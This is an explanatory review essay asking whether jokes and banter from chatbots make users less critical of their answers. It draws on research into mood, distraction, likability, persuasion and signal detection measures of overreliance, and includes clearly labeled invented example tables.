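# Does playful rapport with chatbots lower users' critical scrutiny?

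## What counts as playful rapport, and what counts as critical scrutiny?

People joke with AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Amazon's Alexa, and many of these programs joke back. They answer questions in ordinary language, and they can give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it is afraid of the dark, and it replies that it keeps a night-light on in the server room. The user teases it about the electricity bill, then asks which animals, apart from primates, were the first shown to recognize themselves in a mirror. The chatbot answers that Asian elephants were, and adds that they have never forgotten how good they looked. The correct answer is bottlenose dolphins. Would the user have been more likely to catch the mistake if the chatbot had given the same answer without the banter?

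The trivia question was used in a real study, *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026). Participants had a chatbot at hand, and for some of them its answer was the elephants. The chatbots in the study did not joke. Playful rapport could change the imagined user's response in at least three ways. The user may like the chatbot more, accept more of its answers, both right and wrong, or get worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Any of these could happen without the others, and researchers measure them with different instruments, so a finding about one is weak evidence about the rest.

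### Humor, banter and warmth

Ceha, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Can a Humorous Conversational Agent Enhance Learning Experience and Outcomes?*, describe humor as verbal or nonverbal communication meant to produce laughter and mirth. By this definition, a joke that falls flat still counts as humor. Banter is humor in which each side responds to the other's jokes with more joking, so a chatbot's opening pun is humor but only leads to banter if the user plays along.

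Users often start the playful exchange. In *Alexa, What Do You Do for Fun?*, Shani, Libov and colleagues (2021) sorted playful requests to Alexa and found that the most common kind treated the assistant as a person, as the title question does. Other users asked it to turn off the moon. At that time, Alexa could answer such requests well only if someone had written a reply in advance. Today's chatbots improvise, which makes extended banter possible.

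Rapport is a friendly, easy relationship between two parties, which can be built through jokes, small talk or a shared history. Playful rapport is the kind that grows out of jokes, teasing, banter or games. People may not want this with a machine. For *What Makes a Good Conversation?*, Clark, Doyle and colleagues (2019) interviewed 17 people at a university, who named humor among the things that make conversation with other people good. When asked about artificial agents, they described the same qualities in almost purely functional terms. They compared talking to an agent with talking to a stranger or a casual acquaintance, and questioned why anyone would need a bond with one. Some of this surely reflects the assistants of 2019, which rarely managed more than a question and a reply. Still, a chatbot does not establish rapport with a user just by telling a joke.

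A warm style uses friendly, caring or enthusiastic wording and may contain no humor. The warm chatbot that Yazan and colleagues built opened with "Amazing question!", added emojis and emotional words, and closed by offering to explore the topic further, but it told no jokes. Humor can also vary while enthusiasm stays the same. Ceha and colleagues had 58 people teach an agent named Sigma to classify rocks. All three versions of Sigma were curious and enthusiastic and typed "haha", but only two joked, so any difference between those two and the third had to come from the humor. In *The Artificial Personality Model*, Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026) also start from a model of machine personality that separates humor from agreeableness, which includes compassion and respect.

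Separating playfulness from warmth matters because many experiments on friendly chatbots vary only the warmth. If emojis and compliments make people accept more wrong answers, jokes may or may not do the same. Unlike a compliment, a joke takes some thought to understand and can signal that the speaker is not entirely serious.

Different kinds of humor could also have opposite effects. Psychologists commonly measure four styles with the Humor Styles Questionnaire, which has 32 statements that people rate from 1 to 7. *The Dark Side of Humor* defines the styles and gives sample statements. Affiliative humor is good-natured joking that brings people closer ("I laugh and joke a lot with my friends"). Aggressive humor builds the joker up at someone else's expense, for example by teasing a person to put them down. People who use self-defeating humor make fun of themselves so that others will like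 them. Self-enhancing humor is the habit of cheering oneself up by finding things funny, and it has little bearing on chatbots.

*No Laughing Matter* arranges the same four styles in a two-by-two grid, by whether the humor enhances or disparages and whether it concerns oneself or others. Self-defeating humor fits awkwardly, since it disparages the joker but serves the relationship. Sigma used the two styles that Ceha and colleagues thought good for relationships. The affiliative version asked, "What's a rock's worst enemy? Paper, haha!" The self-defeating version joked about failing to understand things it had just learned. A person who jokes this way is mostly being modest, but an assistant may really be unreliable, so its joke also gives the user information and could plausibly put them on guard or disarm them. Playful rapport usually means affiliative humor with a little friendly teasing.

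Joking may build rapport even when it comes from a machine, because people apply their social habits to computers. A series of experiments in the 1990s found this tendency, which researchers summed up as "computers are social actors". People rated a computer tutor more highly when that computer asked for the rating than when an identical one in the next room did, much as people soften criticism to someone's face. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) adds that people brought gender expectations to computers and favored computers on their own "team", even while denying that a computer deserved social treatment.

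The politeness result is less secure than its fame suggests. The 1994 experiment had 10 people in each condition. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated it with 132 people in all and found no difference between the groups. Both gave the tutor an average of 5.7, compared with 5.6 and 4.5 in the original experiment. She suggests that people respond socially to a technology while it is new and then stop. Dregger and colleagues hold that the core idea survives, except possibly for desktop computers. Both could be right. The tutor in the experiment avoided the word "I" and showed no emotion, so it is a poor stand-in for a chatbot that teases its user. The failed replication is mainly evidence against the claim that social responses to machines are automatic and permanent.

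### Trust, reliance and scrutiny

Trust is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone whom one cannot monitor. Yazan and colleagues, for instance, measured trust by asking people to rate from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with four statements about trusting chatbots as a source of information.

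Trust and liking can differ. Zhou and colleagues pooled 146 studies that compared how people responded to artificial and human partners that performed equally well. People found the artificial partners less likable but rated them about as high on qualities such as rapport and empathy, and trusted them about as much. The evidence of equal trust was strong where the studies measured behavior, such as taking a risk on the partner, and ambiguous where they used questionnaires.

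Zhou and colleagues use "behavioral trust" to mean something close to what other researchers call reliance, which is acting on the assistant's answer or adopting it. Researchers usually measure reliance as the share of a person's final answers that match the assistant's. Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. But a matching answer does not prove that the assistant caused it, because someone who already believed that answer would have given it without the chatbot. Researchers can better isolate the assistant's influence by recording each person's own answer before showing the advice, then counting how many people switch.

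Critical scrutiny is the effort a user puts into testing a claim before accepting it. The user may think of objections, ask the assistant to justify the claim, or check other sources. To measure whether people checked other sources, earlier work asked them if they had looked anything up, while Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension to log every page a participant opened. Persuasion researchers often ask people to list the thoughts they had while taking in a message, then count the objections.

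Both counts can mislead. A user who knows about the dolphins doesn't need to open a page, and one who opens five may be looking for confirmation. Effort doesn't guarantee a good result either. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments in which searching online made people more likely to believe false news. So a study could find that banter halves the number of pages people open without showing whether they end up believing more falsehoods.

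### Telling right from wrong, or just saying yes more often

To see whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones, a researcher needs to measure how often they accept right answers and how often they reject wrong ones, and needs a way of combining the two rates. Either rate alone can be misleading, because a user who accepts every answer will get a perfect score on the first and a user who rejects every answer will get a perfect score on the second, though neither is distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

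Signal detection theory supplies one. It is a general method for studying yes-or-no judgments; *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses it to measure how well people tell AI teammates from human ones. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to advice. Accepting right advice is a hit, and accepting wrong advice is a false alarm. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is then

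d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Fifty percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1, and 16 percent becomes about −1. Someone who accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate has a d′ of zero, whatever that rate is. Someone who accepts 84 percent of the right answers and 16 percent of the wrong ones has a d′ of about 2.

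A separate measure, c, captures readiness to accept. It is the average of the same two z-scores, multiplied by −1. A person leans toward accepting when c is negative and toward rejecting when it is positive.

An experiment on used cars shows why it helps to separate playful rapport from critical scrutiny. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to each judge whether the asking prices of 16 cars from a German car website were reasonable or too high. A multi-modal AI system, which takes in more than one kind of data, gave them advice based on the photographs and technical specifications, without any jokes or chatting. Three car experts had determined the right answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right on 75 percent of them.

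One group of 60 saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another group of 60 saw the overall verdict and separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications, each with a short explanation. The second group followed correct advice more often, 77.4 percent of the time compared with 67.8 percent in the first group. They also followed wrong advice more often, 64.6 percent of the time compared with 56.2 percent.

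Mishra and colleagues did not calculate d′ or c, but both can be calculated from their percentages. The last row of the table is an invented case in which acceptance of wrong advice rises by the same amount but acceptance of right advice does not change.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 0.31 | −0.31 | 61.8% |
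| Separate verdicts with explanations | 77.4% | 64.6% | 0.38 | −0.56 | 66.9% |
| Invented case | 67.8% | 64.6% | 0.09 | −0.42 | 59.7% |

In the real experiment, discrimination barely changed. The difference between 0.31 and 0.38 has a standard error of roughly 0.14 even if we treat every judgment as independent, so it could easily be noise. Participants' readiness to accept what the AI said did change. Mishra and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a different way, finding that the groups differed almost exactly as they would if people had simply agreed with the AI more often in all cases. Correct decisions still rose by five percentage points because the AI was usually right.

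In the invented case, d′ falls from 0.31 to 0.09, which means people can barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Overreliance rises from 56.2 to 64.6 percent, exactly as in the real experiment, so an experimenter who showed people only wrong answers could not distinguish the two cases.

If joking with a chatbot made users readier to accept everything it said, whether that harmed them would depend on how often the chatbot was right and how much harm its errors did. At the car buyers' acceptance rates, the general rise in acceptance increases the share of correct decisions as long as the AI is right more than about 47 percent of the time. But users can still end up worse off. Out of 100 decisions at 75 percent accuracy, people follow about seven more pieces of right advice and about two more pieces of wrong advice, so they lose overall if each accepted error does five times as much harm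 as a followed right answer does good. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes overreliance in these terms, as a standard for acceptance that is too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict. If a chatbot made people too ready to accept its advice, the sensible response would be more caution where errors do a lot of harm.

If joking instead lowered d′, as in the invented case, users would accept more errors with no offsetting benefit, however accurate the chatbot was. They would need help spotting errors. General caution would be a poor remedy, because people who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones would reject right answers too.

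A loss of discrimination would also be hard to detect, because people start with so little of it. Berger and colleagues analyzed more than 41,000 judgments in 10 datasets, on subjects from skin cancer to deepfake videos, and concluded that people cannot discriminate well enough between correct and incorrect AI advice. When people's first answer differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer 34 percent of the time when it was right and 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. Those pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.43, close to that of the car buyers. They also give a c of about +0.63, a clear lean toward rejecting advice, partly because the calculation leaves out cases where the person and the AI already agreed. Because d′ is already this low, an experiment on joking chatbots would need to test users on many right and wrong answers before failing to find a drop would be good evidence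 that there wasn't one.

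## How could joking change the way a person weighs a claim?

Joking with a chatbot could make a user more willing to accept claims, make them worse at telling good claims from bad ones, or do neither, depending on how the jokes affect their thinking. Psychologists have studied much the same problem for decades with advertisements, speeches and comedy clips. They have proposed several ways humor could lower critical scrutiny and a few ways it could raise it.

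### Arguments and cues

Most of this research starts from Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model and Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model. Schwarz, Bless and Bohner (1990) explain in *Mood and persuasion* that both theories hold that a person can judge a message by thinking through its arguments or by relying on a cue, such as the speaker's prestige or likability. Cues can sway people who pay little attention to the arguments. Petty and Cacioppo call these two ways of judging a message the central and peripheral routes, and Chaiken calls them systematic and heuristic processing. *Central and Peripheral Routes* presents the two routes as the themes common to many older theories of persuasion.

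People think carefully when they are both motivated and able to. Someone about to spend their own money has a reason to examine a sales pitch, but can't do it well if they are doing sums while they listen.

The theories differ on whether people can weigh arguments and rely on cues, such as the speaker's manner, at the same time. In Petty and Cacioppo's model, people rely less on cues as they think more about the arguments. In Chaiken's model, people can use both, especially when they want to get the answer right and the arguments aren't enough to decide it. Chatbots often give an answer without any argument. A user who doubts the answer about elephants and mirrors but knows nothing about animal cognition can judge it only by the chatbot's manner, unless they look it up.

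The effect of a joke also depends on how much thought a person was already going to give the claim. Petty and Briñol (2015), in *Emotion and persuasion*, argue that a feeling such as amusement works as a simple cue when people are thinking very little and can bias their thoughts when they are thinking hard. It changes how much they think mainly when nothing else has already determined this. By this reasoning, a joke is unlikely to stop a parent from thinking hard about the dose of a child's medicine, and a person idly asking trivia questions applies little scrutiny to begin with. A joke is most likely to change the scrutiny of people between these extremes.

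### Testing how carefully people think

Researchers test how carefully people are thinking by giving some participants strong arguments for a conclusion and others weak arguments for the same conclusion. People who think carefully should find the strong arguments much more persuasive. People who don't will miss the merits of the strong arguments and the flaws of the weak ones, so both will persuade them about equally. The researchers then add a joke, or another feature they are studying, to half of the messages and see whether the difference in persuasiveness changes.

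Suppose a chatbot argues that a town should replace its streetlights. The strong version of its argument is that the new lamps would halve the electricity bill, and the weak version is that the mayor's cousin has some and likes them. Users rate their agreement from 1 to 9. All the figures in this table are invented.

| | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jokes | 7 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
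| Jokes make users think less | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Jokes make users think more | 8 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Jokes only make the chatbot more likable | 8 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

If jokes made users think less or more, average agreement in this example would stay at 5, and an experimenter who looked only at the average would conclude that the jokes had no effect. If jokes only made the chatbot likable, agreement would rise by a point for both kinds of argument, and the gap between them would stay the same.

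A smaller gap between how persuasive people find strong and weak arguments doesn't prove that they are thinking less deeply, because they might be thinking as hard as before but accepting weaker arguments. Researchers therefore often examine participants' listed thoughts and ask them to rate the arguments.

The gap resembles discrimination (d′), the ability to tell true claims from false ones, but a strong argument can support a false claim. If a chatbot argues convincingly for a wrong answer, thinking harder about the argument might only make a user more confident in that answer. Careful thought protects people from errors that are poorly argued or conflict with something they know.

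Cline and Kellaris (1999) tested humor with weaker and stronger arguments in a laboratory experiment using print ads for a convenience good, the kind of product people buy without much thought. The jokes were incidental to the sales message. Humorous ads did better with weaker arguments and worse with stronger ones. If the jokes had only made the ads more likable, they should have helped regardless of argument strength, so the result suggests that they led people to think less carefully. The experiment doesn't establish why humor would have this effect, but the two main possible explanations are that jokes put people in a good mood and that jokes distract them.

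### Good moods

Gerd Bohner tried a version of the argument test on 52 people who were about to use a public telephone in a German city. Half of them found a one-mark coin in the booth, which pretests had shown improved people's mood. A woman then asked to make her call first. Among people who had found no coin, 92 percent agreed when she explained that she had to reach her boss in the next five minutes, and 39 percent agreed when she gave no good reason. Among people who had found a coin, the figures were 75 and 50 percent. Schwarz and colleagues report that the two groups agreed about equally often overall, but the woman's reason mattered less to the people in a good mood. With so few people, this difference in the effect of her reason was not statistically significant.

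Bless, Bohner and colleagues (1990) ran a more controlled experiment with 87 women at a German university, reported in another paper titled *Mood and persuasion*. Each student spent 15 minutes describing a happy or an unhappy event from her life, then heard a recorded case for raising student services fees, with either strong or weak arguments. The researchers told some students that the study was about understanding language and others that it was about evaluating arguments. Afterwards the students recommended a fee. A comparison group that heard no recording recommended an average of 48.44 German marks.

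| Mood and supposed purpose of the study | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhappy, understanding language | 54.00 | 48.75 | 5.25 |
| Happy, understanding language | 51.11 | 56.43 | −5.32 |
| Unhappy, evaluating arguments | 59.29 | 45.63 | 13.66 |
| Happy, evaluating arguments | 53.98 | 47.78 | 6.20 |

Happy students who thought the study was about language responded no more favorably to strong arguments than to weak ones. On a separate 1-to-9 approval scale, they averaged 4.6 after strong arguments and 4.7 after weak ones. When the researchers told happy students to evaluate the arguments, the students again responded more favorably to the strong ones.

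When asked to rate the arguments, happy and unhappy students alike gave the strong ones about 6.0 out of 9 and the weak ones about 3.5. The happy students had noticed that the weak arguments were weak, or could work it out when asked, but had not used this in forming their opinion of the fee. Similarly, a cheerful user might accept a poorly supported answer from a chatbot, even if they would have rated its reasons as weak when asked.

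The happy students still objected to the arguments. Objections made up 55 percent of their listed thoughts after strong arguments and 50 percent after weak ones, compared with 35 and 59 percent among unhappy students. Good moods had weakened the link between objections and argument quality, which a simple count of objections would not have shown.

The groups in this experiment had only about 10 students each, like those in the computer-tutor experiment that Heyselaar could not reproduce. Schwarz and colleagues list several other experiments with the same pattern, although most came from two teams that also worked together. In this experiment, all the students who heard the recording were either happy or unhappy, so we can't tell whether good moods made people careless or bad moods made them careful. This matters because a joking chatbot will more often cheer up someone who was neither happy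 nor unhappy.

Mackie and Worth (1989) compared happy people with people in a neutral mood. On a computer screen, participants read a message that went against their views. Some had just enough time to read it once, and others could take as long as they liked. When time was short, strong arguments persuaded the neutral readers more than weak ones did, but the strength of the arguments made no difference to the happy readers. When time was unlimited, the happy readers spent longer on the message than the neutral readers and responded to the quality of its arguments. Mackie and Worth found the same pattern with a second topic and a second way of putting people in a good mood.

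They concluded that good moods use up some of the mental capacity needed to think about a message. Schwarz and colleagues think a lack of motivation is a more likely explanation. In their view, people in a good mood assume their surroundings are safe and see less need for careful analysis. They point out that happy students in the fee experiment responded to argument quality when instructed to, even though the recording played at the same speed. They also suspect that people told to take as long as they like infer that the experimenter wants a considered answer. A later review, *Affective Ingredients*, also argues against the capacity explanation, citing evidence that good moods might not reduce capacity and could even increase it.

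<br>

For chatbots, a lack of motivation would be a more worrying explanation than reduced capacity. Users can make up for reduced capacity by rereading a reply as often as they like, but only if they are motivated to do so.

Wegener, Petty and Smith (1995), in *Positive mood can increase or decrease message scrutiny*, replied that happy people pay more attention than others to whether an activity will keep them happy, and think carefully when it will. They called this the hedonic contingency view. Happy students might therefore avoid dwelling on a case for higher fees, which few would enjoy. In the first experiment, happy people scrutinized a message more than people in a neutral mood did, as long as it didn't threaten their mood. In the second, happy people scrutinized an uplifting message more than sad people did, and a depressing message less.

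If this view is right, banter could make users more careful about a chatbot's vacation suggestions and less careful about what it says about a worrying medical result. That would be worse overall, because mistakes about unpleasant subjects often do more harm.

### Joking before or after the claim

The timing of a good mood may matter as much as the topic of the message. Schwarz and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bless and Schwarz put students in a good or bad mood either before they heard the arguments or afterwards, just before they gave their opinion. Students who were happy before the message approved of the fee about equally after strong and weak arguments (3.6 and 3.4 out of 9). Among students put in a mood after the message, the gap between strong and weak arguments was wider for the happy students (5.2 and 1.6) than for the unhappy ones (3.8 and 2.3).

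Their explanation is that happy people simplify whatever task they are doing. While listening, they skip over the details. When they give an opinion, they rely on a general impression, such as that the arguments were pretty good, which leads to a more extreme opinion than a set of mixed details would. Another possibility, from Petty and Briñol's theory, is that people who become happy after thinking about a message feel more confident in whatever they thought of it, including their objections.

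In a follow-up by Bless and Mackie, participants took in a message with either strong or weak arguments, and either rated the quality of the arguments or counted them. They then watched five minutes of the comedy show *Saturday Night Live*, a neutral clip about corking wine, or a sad clip, and gave their opinion. Among people who had rated the arguments, comedy did not reduce the gap in opinion between strong and weak arguments, which was 2.7 points after the comedy and 2.2 after the wine clip. Among people who had only counted the arguments, the gap was 1.1 points after the wine clip and disappeared after the comedy.

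This suggests that laughter is less of a problem for people who have already judged a claim. A user who considers an answer before reaching a joke at the end may be safer than one who trades jokes with the chatbot for ten minutes before asking. The two experiments only weakly support this specific prediction, but researchers could easily test it by varying whether the joke comes before or after the answer.

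### Moods and the detection of falsehoods

The experiments on arguments don't show whether amused people believe more falsehoods. Joseph Forgas and Rebekah East came closer to testing this in *On being happy and gullible* (2008). They used films to put participants in different moods, then showed them videos of people denying a theft. Half of the people in the videos were lying, and all of them stood to win free movie tickets if viewers believed them. Forgas and East concluded that good moods reduced both skepticism and the ability to detect deception, while bad moods increased both.

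In a later account, *On The Role of Affect in Interpersonal Trust*, Forgas reports that only the sad viewers detected lies better than chance. Viewers in a neutral mood did no better than chance, so they had little ability that a good mood could reduce. The experiment is therefore better evidence that sadness improves lie detection than that happiness impairs it.

*The influence of affective states on the process of lie detection* offers a possible reason. People tend to look for lies in a speaker's gestures and expressions, although what the speaker says is a better guide. The paper's theory predicts that happy people will attend more to the speaker's manner and sad people more to the content. A text chatbot has no face, but it still has a manner, which doesn't show whether its answers are right.

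Forgas also describes an experiment in which he and his colleagues asked people to rate how meaningful they found sentences made by randomly combining New Age or psychological jargon. Happy people saw more meaning in them than people in a neutral or bad mood did. Happy people were also worse than sad people at telling sound information from misleading information, as measured by d′. People who found more meaning in the nonsense tended to be slightly more confident in their answers.

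In another of his experiments, people judged 30 obscure claims, such as that horseshoe crabs have copper in their blood instead of iron. Half the claims were true. Happy people were more inclined to believe claims printed in high contrast, which made them easier to read, but sad people were not. Chatbots' answers are almost always easy to read, whether or not they are true, so trusting claims because they are easy to read would serve users badly.

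Most of these moods came from memories, films or test results. In the fee experiment, spending 15 minutes writing about a happy event instead of an unhappy one changed people's mood by only about one point out of nine. A single pun in a chat probably affects mood less, though a long, funny conversation might affect it as much or more.

### Distraction and resistance

Jokes could also lower scrutiny by taking up attention, even if they don't change anyone's mood. Bless and colleagues tested distraction in a second experiment with 75 female students, half of whom solved simple sums while listening to the case for higher fees. Among unhappy students, the sums removed the advantage that strong arguments had over weak ones. The sums made no difference among happy students, presumably because they were not examining the arguments anyway. If jokes work in the same way, their effects on mood and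 attention may not be additive, because a user whom the chatbot has already cheered up may be scrutinizing its claims too little for distraction to matter much.

The psychologist Madelijn Strick and her colleagues think humor disarms people who expect manipulation because it distracts them. *Those who laugh are defenseless* (2012) reports three experiments that tested this idea, and Jarrett (2012) describes one of them in detail in *Humour reduces our resistance to aggressive marketing*. The researchers first told half of 86 Dutch students that a cunning supermarket manager was helping with the study and planned to bombard students with ads and even use subliminal messages. All the students then saw pictures of 12 foreign peppermint brands, each paired with a funny text, a pleasant but unfunny text, a simple math problem or a neutral text that took no effort.

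Three minutes later, the researchers measured what the students associated with the brands. They briefly showed a brand and then a word that the students had to classify as positive or negative. If people have good associations with a brand, seeing it should help them recognize positive words faster. Students who had heard about the manager tended to form negative associations with the brands, except those that came with a joke or a math problem. Pleasant texts created positive associations whether or not they were funny.

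Humor therefore blocked people's resistance by distracting them, and made them like the brand by being pleasant. A math problem had only the first effect, and a pleasant text without a joke had only the second. In another experiment, with energy drinks and pictures, students who had reason to be suspicious wanted more discount coupons for brands that came with funny or distracting pictures. But jokes also made students remember the brands less well.

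These results apply best to users who start out suspicious of a chatbot, because someone who already trusts it has little resistance for a joke to block. The experiments also gave students no claims to evaluate. They found that humor can block bad feelings about a brand of peppermints, but they don't show that it would lead users to accept a wrong answer.

Jokes can also provoke reactance, the anger and counterarguing that people show when they feel pushed. *Two Sides of the Same Quip* (2025) describes an April 2021 experiment with 190 Americans who were not fully vaccinated against COVID-19. They read a supposed tweet from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that urged them, either politely or forcefully, to get vaccinated. Some versions included a joke that anyone who had survived an arcade ball pit didn't need to worry about what was in the vaccine.

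The joke didn't make the forceful wording feel less pushy. People who found the tweet funnier showed less reactance, and the researchers estimate that the joke lowered reactance by 0.17 points by amusing people. But it also raised reactance by 0.33 points regardless of how funny people found it. The net effect was more reactance, perhaps because the agency seemed flippant or because people discounted the message as just a joke. The evidence for the reduction is weaker than the evidence for the increase, because the researchers assigned the joke at random but couldn't assign how funny people found it. People who were already friendly to vaccination may have been more likely to find the joke funny.

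### Liking whoever tells the joke

Humor can also make people like its source, and both theories treat likability as a typical cue. In the simplest case, a user who liked the chatbot would more readily accept all its claims, strong or weak, but would think about them just as carefully. In signal detection terms, c would fall and d′ would stay the same.

For *Humor in Advertisements Enhances Product Liking by Mere Association*, Strick, van Baaren and colleagues made a mock magazine with funny and unfunny cartoons and consistently placed one of two products near the funny ones. People came to like that product more, although the cartoons had nothing to do with it. A chatbot's jokes might similarly improve people's opinion of whatever it recommends.

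Thinking hard may not prevent this. Petty and Briñol describe an experiment in which people watched a humorous or a neutral television program that included an ad for a pen. The researchers had told some of them that they would get to choose a free pen afterward, which gave them a reason to think about the ad, and told the others that they would choose a brand of coffee. The humorous program made both groups like the pen more. In the pen group, it did so by giving people more favorable thoughts about the pen. The coffee group liked the pen more without any such change in their thoughts. A careful user in a good mood might likewise examine a chatbot's answer at length and think of mostly good things about it.

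Careful people may even rely more on cues when they have little else to go on, as Chaiken's model predicts. Schwarz and colleagues report an experiment in which 64 people got good or bad results on a bogus aptitude test, which put them in a good or bad mood. A woman then asked each of them to donate to a group for disabled students, giving a single strong or weak reason and showing them a list of either 2 or 19 earlier donors. When the reason was weak, 88 percent of people in a bad mood donated if the list was long, compared with 25 percent if it was short. The length of the list had no significant effect on people in a good mood. With about eight people in each group, the percentages are very rough. Still, the result suggests that a chatbot's charm might sway even a skeptical, attentive user when it gives an answer without reasons.

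The style of humor could determine which mechanism matters most. *The effectiveness of humor in persuasion* (2001), a study of 148 Canadian business students taking ethics training, started from the predictions that cartoons would make people like the source, ironic wisecracks would distract them from counterarguments, and self-effacing jokes would make the source more credible. If the last prediction is right, a chatbot's jokes about its own mistakes would be more likely to lower users' guard than to raise it.

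### Humor that makes people think harder

The theories covered so far treat humor mostly as a source of pleasure or distraction and pay little attention to how people work out a joke. Research on humor in the media has the same gap. In *The Effects of Humor in the Media*, Miczo and Zhao reviewed 34 experiments and found that only about 21 percent used a theory of humor.

To get a typical joke, people have to notice something that doesn't fit and work out how it makes sense. This takes attention and thought, which might spill over to the rest of the message. *Communicating Microplastic Health Risks*, a bachelor's thesis (Steneker, 2025), cites eye-tracking research in which humorous health messages held people's attention longer than serious ones and led to more elaborate thinking.

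Humor may draw people's attention to the joke rather than the claim. In three studies, Hansen, Strick and colleagues found that humor improved memory of the advertisement but impaired memory of the product (*Exploring memory for product names advertised with humour*). Steneker notes other research suggesting that humor is less likely to make thinking shallow when it is closely related to the message's subject.

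Even a joke closely related to a claim might not help users catch an error. The imagined chatbot joked that elephants had never forgotten how good they looked in the mirror. To get the joke, a user has to connect elephants' famous memory with the claim that they recognized themselves, which means thinking about the claim, but only as if it were true. A joke about how often chatbots mix up their animals would direct the same effort toward considering whether the chatbot had made a mistake.

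In *How humor can promote central-route persuasion* (2021), Strick argues that humor can encourage people to think hard about subjects that matter to them if it evokes both positive and negative feelings. She accepts that purely positive humor persuades people only when they don't much care about the subject. But many jokes also make people feel sad, envious or ashamed, and research on ambivalence has found that mixed feelings lead people to think more carefully. She calls this kind of humor two-sided, and her examples include political satire and stage comedy. She describes the evidence as preliminary.

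Steneker's own results offer some support. In an online survey, she showed 205 people comics about microplastics. Those who saw either of two humorous comics reported thinking more about the subject than those who saw a serious one, and only negative emotions, particularly disgust, helped explain the difference. However, she relied on self-reports, and people may have been thinking about how disgusting microplastics are without testing any claim about them.

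*Using humor to engage the public on climate change* (2019) doesn't test Strick's theory, though its results might seem to contradict it. In an experiment with 141 people, satire from *The Onion* that ironically called global warming a hoax led to more thinking and counterarguing, while people quickly discounted a "two-sided" video from the Weather Channel. The video was called two-sided because it made fun of both believers and skeptics, not because it caused mixed feelings.

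Strick would expect the good-natured jokes of playful rapport to encourage shallow thinking, if they have any effect. Under her theory, teasing is more likely to encourage scrutiny. If a chatbot teased a user for believing its last answer too quickly, the joke could be both funny and slightly embarrassing, and the embarrassment might make the user check the next answer.

### What each mechanism predicts

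In the table, a weak claim is one with poor support. Several mechanisms would lead users to accept more weak claims, so a rise in acceptance alone would not show which one caused it.

| How joking might act | Attention to the claim | Objections | Acceptance of weak claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| It distracts the user | Falls | Fewer, and less related to the quality of the claim | Rises, while acceptance of strong claims falls |
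| It puts the user in a good mood and reduces the motive to think | Falls, unless something prompts the user to evaluate the claim | About as many, but less related to the quality of the claim | Rises if the joking comes before the claim; may fall if it comes after |
| It puts the user in a good mood that they want to keep | Rises for pleasant subjects, falls for unpleasant ones | Better aimed at weak claims on pleasant subjects, worse on unpleasant ones | Falls for pleasant subjects, rises for unpleasant ones |
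| It makes the chatbot likable | No change | No change if the user is thinking little; fewer if the user is thinking hard | Rises, along with acceptance of strong claims |
| It blocks resistance | Falls | Fewer from users who started out suspicious | Rises among those users |
| It irritates the user | No clear prediction | More, whatever the quality of the claim | Falls, along with acceptance of strong claims |
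| It holds attention and takes thought to understand | Rises if the joke is about the claim | More against weak claims, unless the joke takes the claim for granted | Falls if the user tests the claim |
| It causes mixed feelings | Rises | More against weak claims | Falls |

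## Do people argue less with a message that makes them laugh?

People usually report fewer objections to a message when they find it funny. The difference is small, and it could mean that they scrutinized the message less, liked the speaker more or already agreed. They are also more likely to dismiss a funny message as "just a joke", which researchers call message discounting. A comedian's audience may therefore not argue with a claim but still not believe it. People who joke with a chatbot may not discount its factual claims in this way, because the chatbot usually makes them separately from its jokes.

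### Jokes by Bill Maher and Chris Rock

Much of the later research builds on *All Joking Aside* (2007), in which Robin Nabi, Emily Moyer-Gusé and Sahara Byrne reported two studies of comedy about social issues. In the first, 212 students read monologues by the American political comedian Bill Maher. They rated how funny the monologue was and answered questions about their response to it and their views on the issue.

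| Response to the monologue | Correlation with how funny students found it |
|---|---|
| Liking Maher | .51 |
| Thinking about the message in depth | .22 |
| Arguing against the message | −.24 |
| Setting the message aside as a joke | .15 |
| Agreeing with the message afterward | .02 |

Based on squared correlations, how funny students found Maher accounts for about a quarter of the variation in how much they liked him, but only about 6 percent in how much they argued with him. How funny they found him was almost unrelated to their final opinions, although with 212 students the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −.12 to .15.

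Nabi and her colleagues then used a path model, which estimates how much of the link between two measures runs through others. Students who found Maher funnier liked him more and thought about his message more deeply, and both of these were linked to less counterarguing. After accounting for them, the model showed no direct link between funniness and counterarguing.

If the same is true of chatbots, a joke that users don't find funny would do little to reduce their scrutiny, and a chatbot they like for some other reason might reduce it without joking.

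The students who laughed more said they had thought more about the message, yet they objected to it less. This is hard to explain if jokes lower scrutiny by distracting people or putting them in a good mood, because people who laugh more should then think less about the message. Nabi and her colleagues concluded that people process jokes carefully but not critically. Readers have to pay attention to get a joke, but they are reading to enjoy it and aren't looking for flaws. When asked for their opinion on the issue, they remember that it was only a joke and give it little weight.

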